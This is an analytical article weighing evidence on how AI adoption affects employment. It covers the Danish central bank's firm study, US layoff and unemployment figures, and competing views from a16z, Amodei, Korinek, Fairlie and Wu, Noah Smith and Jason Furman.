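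In September 2026, economists at Danmarks Nationalbank, the country's central bank, published a less reassuring result. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses an official survey that asks firms about their technology. It compares employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with the path that firm had been on. Relative to non-adopters, adopters were 6% below their path after two years and 11% below by late 2025. If non-adopters had kept exactly to their own paths, an adopter on course to employ 50 people by then would have had 44 or 45.

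The firms that adopted chatbots mostly hired fewer people and did not lay off more. Their hiring fell 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below trend in others, while wages did not respond. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent employees.

*Prompting Change*, an earlier version that Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) presented in June, put the shortfall at about 8% over two years and found it mainly among people under 30 and the highly educated. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the bank's September analysis. This pattern conflicts with the finding that young workers fared no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.

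The longer period explains only part of the conflict. The bank's estimate had already reached 6% after two years, about when Humlum and Vestergaard's records end, yet they had ruled out anything above 2%. The two studies also define adoption differently. The bank compared firms that said they used AI of any kind with firms that said they did not, whereas many workers in Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group used chatbots on their own initiative. Humlum and Vestergaard also sampled workers, more than a quarter of them in the public sector, so small private firms may count for less in their averages. But firm size may not explain the difference, because Bonin and colleagues found a broadly similar decline when they gave larger firms more weight.

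The bank's method also has a weakness. The June version estimated each firm's expected path by drawing a straight line through its employment before 2023. A firm that had hired unusually fast during the pandemic would drop below that line once its hiring returned to normal. Comparing firms of similar size in the same industry reduces this risk. When the researchers also reweighted the non-adopters to resemble adopters in earlier size, hours and pay, the estimated decline grew to about 14%. This makes the result hard to dismiss, but it still depends on a guess about how firms would have grown without AI.

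Small firms that adopted AI early employ too few people to move total national employment. Employment fell in AI-exposed industries, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the fall to adoption. The June slides show no clear divergence between the employment rates of younger and older people across Denmark. Total effects could grow as more firms adopt AI, since 59% of Danish firms now use it, according to Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, told reporters that people who might have joined the adopting firms had apparently found work elsewhere. She inferred this from steady total employment, because nobody can identify the people those firms would otherwise have hired.

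## How each side of the debate reads the results

Total employment has held up in the United States too. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. Even if none of those people had found work again, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

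The layoff count could be too high or too low. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), suggests that some companies are really cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, or because they hired too many people in the pandemic. But the count leaves out people whom firms never hired, who account for most of the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs.

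Hardly anyone disputes that the totals are roughly flat. People who say that fears of job loss rest on the lump of labour fallacy treat this as confirmation. People who expect large job losses think they have yet to come, or have so far reached only the young. Others think it is too early to tell, or that something besides AI explains young workers' difficulties. All these views fit with 4.0% unemployment in late 2026, so the totals can't yet show which is right.

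### Flat totals as confirmation

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sets out the fallacy charge in full in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from May 2026. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in calming fears about the technology. The essay calls talk of a permanent underclass the lump of labour fallacy "with updated branding". It accepts that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some occupations, but denies that this will cause permanent unemployment across the economy.

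The research that a16z quotes does support the view that overall employment has changed little. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, concluded in April 2026 that its data mostly showed stability across the economy, and that anxiety about AI's current effect on the labour market was largely speculative. In a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, more than 90% of firms, on average across four surveys, estimated that AI had had no impact over the past three years. SIEPR reports that 80% of executives told the Atlanta Fed that AI had yet to change their headcount or improve productivity. In a footnote, a16z concedes that although most firms expect no change, expectations lean towards job cuts.

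The Census Bureau found that only about 5% of firms using AI reported any effect on headcount, with 2.3% reporting an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The bureau estimates that about 20% of firms use AI, so around one firm in a hundred has noticed a change. When the bureau gave larger firms more weight, the share reporting an increase rose to 3.7% and the share reporting a decrease rose to 2.4%.

These percentages count firms, not jobs, so a firm that adds one person cancels out a firm that cuts 500. They also depend on what managers attribute to AI. If a junior analyst leaves and the team copes with a chatbot, the manager may leave the post unfilled without thinking of it as a job that AI removed. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects show up more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, according to SIEPR.

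Studies of firms that adopted AI also have conflicting results. SIEPR cites research by Ramp, an expense management company, in which employment at these firms grew by 10% over two years. The Danish central bank found that employment at adopting firms fell 6% below its expected path, also over two years. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, which might have grown quickly without AI, so the Ramp result is weak evidence that AI creates jobs.

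a16z cites historical examples as longer-term evidence. After spreadsheets arrived, the US lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. Travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, but average weekly pay there has risen from 87% to 99% of the overall average. These examples are good evidence against a fixed amount of work, but they don't show what happened to the bookkeepers. The totals would look the same whether bookkeepers retrained as analysts or retired early while new graduates took the analyst jobs. Average pay at travel agencies could have risen because the lowest-paid agents left.

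The essay treats the decline in exposed entry-level jobs as an exception to the "no change" story and as part of a reallocation between jobs. It notes that the same research found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. The US payroll records only partly support this reading. Young workers' gains in less exposed jobs did not offset their losses, and their employment had no clear link to the use of AI to assist workers.

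Job losses in one group don't show what has happened to total employment, so citing them neither assumes that the amount of work is fixed, which is the lump of labour fallacy, nor proves that it is. The figures a16z cites count against the claim that mass unemployment is already here, but they don't address concerns about graduates who trained for office work.

The flat totals are also a weaker test than a16z suggests. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes a16z's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, as saying that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. If so, steady employment from 2023 to 2025 shows only that weak AI did not destroy many jobs, and is little evidence of what stronger AI would do.

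The essay goes further and suggests that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed, because of the construction of data centres. Goldman's estimates seem to support this, with construction work tied to data centres at 319,000 jobs above trend, compared with 208,000 layoffs. But the layoff figure excludes hires that employers would otherwise have made. The construction jobs also depend on continued building, and a graduate who wanted to write software can't easily become an electrician.

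### Young workers as a first sign of larger losses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Anthropic sells AI models, so a forecast that such models will soon do most office work is also good advertising. But he has also proposed taxes that could fall on AI companies.

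In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei responds to the lump of labour charge. He agrees that the amount of work is not fixed, and that farm workers found other jobs once machines did nearly all of their work. But he argues that AI may prevent that move because it increasingly matches people's general mental abilities, and so "will also be good at the new jobs" that growth creates.

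Two of his other arguments particularly concern young workers. Employers in finance, consulting and law look for similar abilities in beginners, so a graduate whom one field turns away can usually try another, but that won't help if AI affects all three at once. When a machine does 99% of a job, people can make a living by doing far more of the other 1%, but he expects such gaps in AI's abilities to close. Developers can train the next model on whatever the current one does badly, and he says they often fix such weaknesses within months.

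None of this depends on a fixed amount of work. Reinstatement, as Acemoglu and Restrepo describe it, depends on people having an advantage over machines in the new tasks. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) instead models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Output keeps growing as computing power expands, and machines take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the rest. People can still have jobs, but their wages move towards the cost of the computing power that could replace them, so cheap computing would mean low pay.

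Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who now heads Anthropic's research on transformative AI, has a similar concern. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, quotes his warning that labour itself could become "optional for the economy". Korinek, Chad Jones and colleagues at Anthropic have also modelled several scenarios. In the extreme one, which Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses, output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share of it falls from 60% to 45.2%. As a proportion of what output would have been without AI, labour income is then:

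0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.60

Workers as a whole would therefore earn as much as they would have without AI. Tabarrok stresses that workers' share of income can fall without their income falling. But an unchanged total could include large losses for some workers and large gains for others.

The usual economic objection to Amodei's argument is comparative advantage. Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the example of Betty, who can grow either 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam, who can grow either 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. Both can gain if Adam grows carrots and trades some for Betty's bananas.

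Amodei answers that this logic begins to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Suppose the quantities above are for an eight-hour day and Betty becomes 1,000 times as productive. She could then grow 10,000 carrots a day and would need only 23 seconds to match Adam's daily output. If dealing with Adam takes her longer than that, she is better off without him.

The employment data don't yet test this argument. Danish workers took on new tasks that chatbots had created, but those records end in 2024. The US payroll records don't show whether machines are also taking the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.

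Tawil, who sorts opinion into camps, cites the Stanford payroll study as possible evidence for the alarmed camp. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also cites it. Amodei was more cautious, agreeing in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The data are consistent with a wave of job losses starting with junior staff, but also with an AI effect limited to reduced entry-level hiring. Remote work or problems with graduates' education could produce a similar pattern.

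Eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, unemployment was 4.0%, which rules out the fastest version of the forecast but not the slower ones. Rob Atkinson, president of the technology think tank ITIF, argues that even the full forecast would be nothing unusual. He estimates that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal labour market turnover (ITIF, 2025). This comparison is misleading because most people who leave a job leave a vacancy that somebody else can fill, whereas Amodei predicts that the jobs themselves will disappear.

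Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In July 2026 he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Such figures are less informative about people entering the workforce, because statisticians normally classify unemployed people by their last job, and many new graduates have never had one.

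McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities remain uneven, and that there is no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task. Radiology is a well-known example. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. AI has since become common in medical imaging, but radiologists are in short supply, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, decide how urgent a case is and explain the results. An ageing population also needs more scans. McCrory and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long such gaps will last. The record of past forecasts supports McCrory, but those forecasts concerned machines that could do far less than current models.

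Lichtenberg presents Amodei's position as unstable. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. A month later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. The two statements are compatible, because his January essay had treated the first as an early stage of automation and the second as a possible end point. But this makes his view hard to test, since growing employment in an exposed occupation would fit the early stage.

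Korinek agrees that AI has not yet shown up in figures for growth, productivity or unemployment. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports that Korinek points instead to investment in AI, which has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year for two years. He says such spending would be hard to justify if AI stayed as it was last year. The spending is evidence of what investors expect, and investors have often been wrong about new technologies.

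### Too early to tell, or a different cause

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab drew a more limited conclusion from their work than a16z did. SIEPR cites their October 2025 study as evidence that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI had been fairly stable. The lab's later comment about speculation was about the labour market at the time, and it leaves open how AI will affect employment in the future.

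SIEPR's own figures also suggest a weaker labour market generally. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. But these figures cover workers of all ages, so they would hardly change if only the youngest workers were affected. They also use a different exposure measure from the payroll study.

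Fairlie and Wu studied recent graduates in the summer of 2026, when more firms were using AI and a new class was looking for work. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree but no higher qualification and were no longer studying. This group's unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

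Fairlie and Wu found that younger graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. Official figures generally leave out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks, so they also tried a broader definition that includes them. Graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher under this definition, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

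This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment that summer, but weaker evidence against a slower decline, because the authors compared 2026 with the previous four years, when young workers' employment in exposed jobs had already fallen. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. A finding of no significant rise is also less informative than a precise estimate near zero, because a household survey includes relatively few recent graduates and could miss a modest change.

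Fairlie and Wu's result and the payroll study's can both be true, because a graduate who settles for a job less exposed to AI adds to the shortfall without being unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home, which gives some support to people who blame remote work.

The economics writer Noah Smith has doubted the payroll study from the start. In *AI and jobs, again*, a post about the 2025 version on his blog Noahpinion, he asked why AI should hurt only the young. A software company that needs fewer engineers might stop hiring 22-year-olds, but he saw no reason for it to want more 40-year-olds, whose employment was growing. He also pointed out that pay had not fallen. He argued that some group does worse than the rest in any three-year period, so researchers who look for one will find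 it.

That last objection is now somewhat less convincing. The Stanford researchers had chosen their age group by August 2025, and the shortfall has grown since then on their newer measure. Lee Tucker at the Census Bureau found a similar decline. Both results would be surprising if the original finding were a fluke, although the Stanford estimate became weaker under the original sample rules. Smith's point about pay still stands.

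His question about age has a plausible answer, which he added to the post. The economist Joshua Gans suggested that experience makes AI more useful, whereas AI can replace much of what people learn in formal education. An experienced developer can tell when a model's code is wrong, so a firm may want more experienced developers even as it hires fewer beginners. But nobody seems to have predicted a boom for workers in their forties, so this explanation needs independent evidence.

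Jason Furman was a junior member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers' staff in the 1990s and later chaired the council under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95% of his junior job, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts. He says it could not do his job as chair, which was largely meetings, speeches and testimony to Congress. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 or so staff did when he ran it.

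Furman thinks a job's vulnerability to AI depends on its content, not its seniority. At the White House, junior staff at the National Economic Council spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. He thinks most of them are probably safer from AI than more senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, who mainly write analyses. Exposure scores are unlikely to capture that difference, because both councils employ similar kinds of economists.

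Furman describes his post as opinionated and almost free of data, so it gives a reason to expect job losses among young analysts but does not show that they have happened. He worries about people who deny the risks and about "certain pockets of the labor market", words he links to the August 2026 payroll update. Losses in such a pocket can seriously hurt the people in it without moving the national unemployment rate. Employers who stop hiring junior analysts may also eventually run short of experienced staff, because junior analysts learn by doing the work that he thinks AI can now do.
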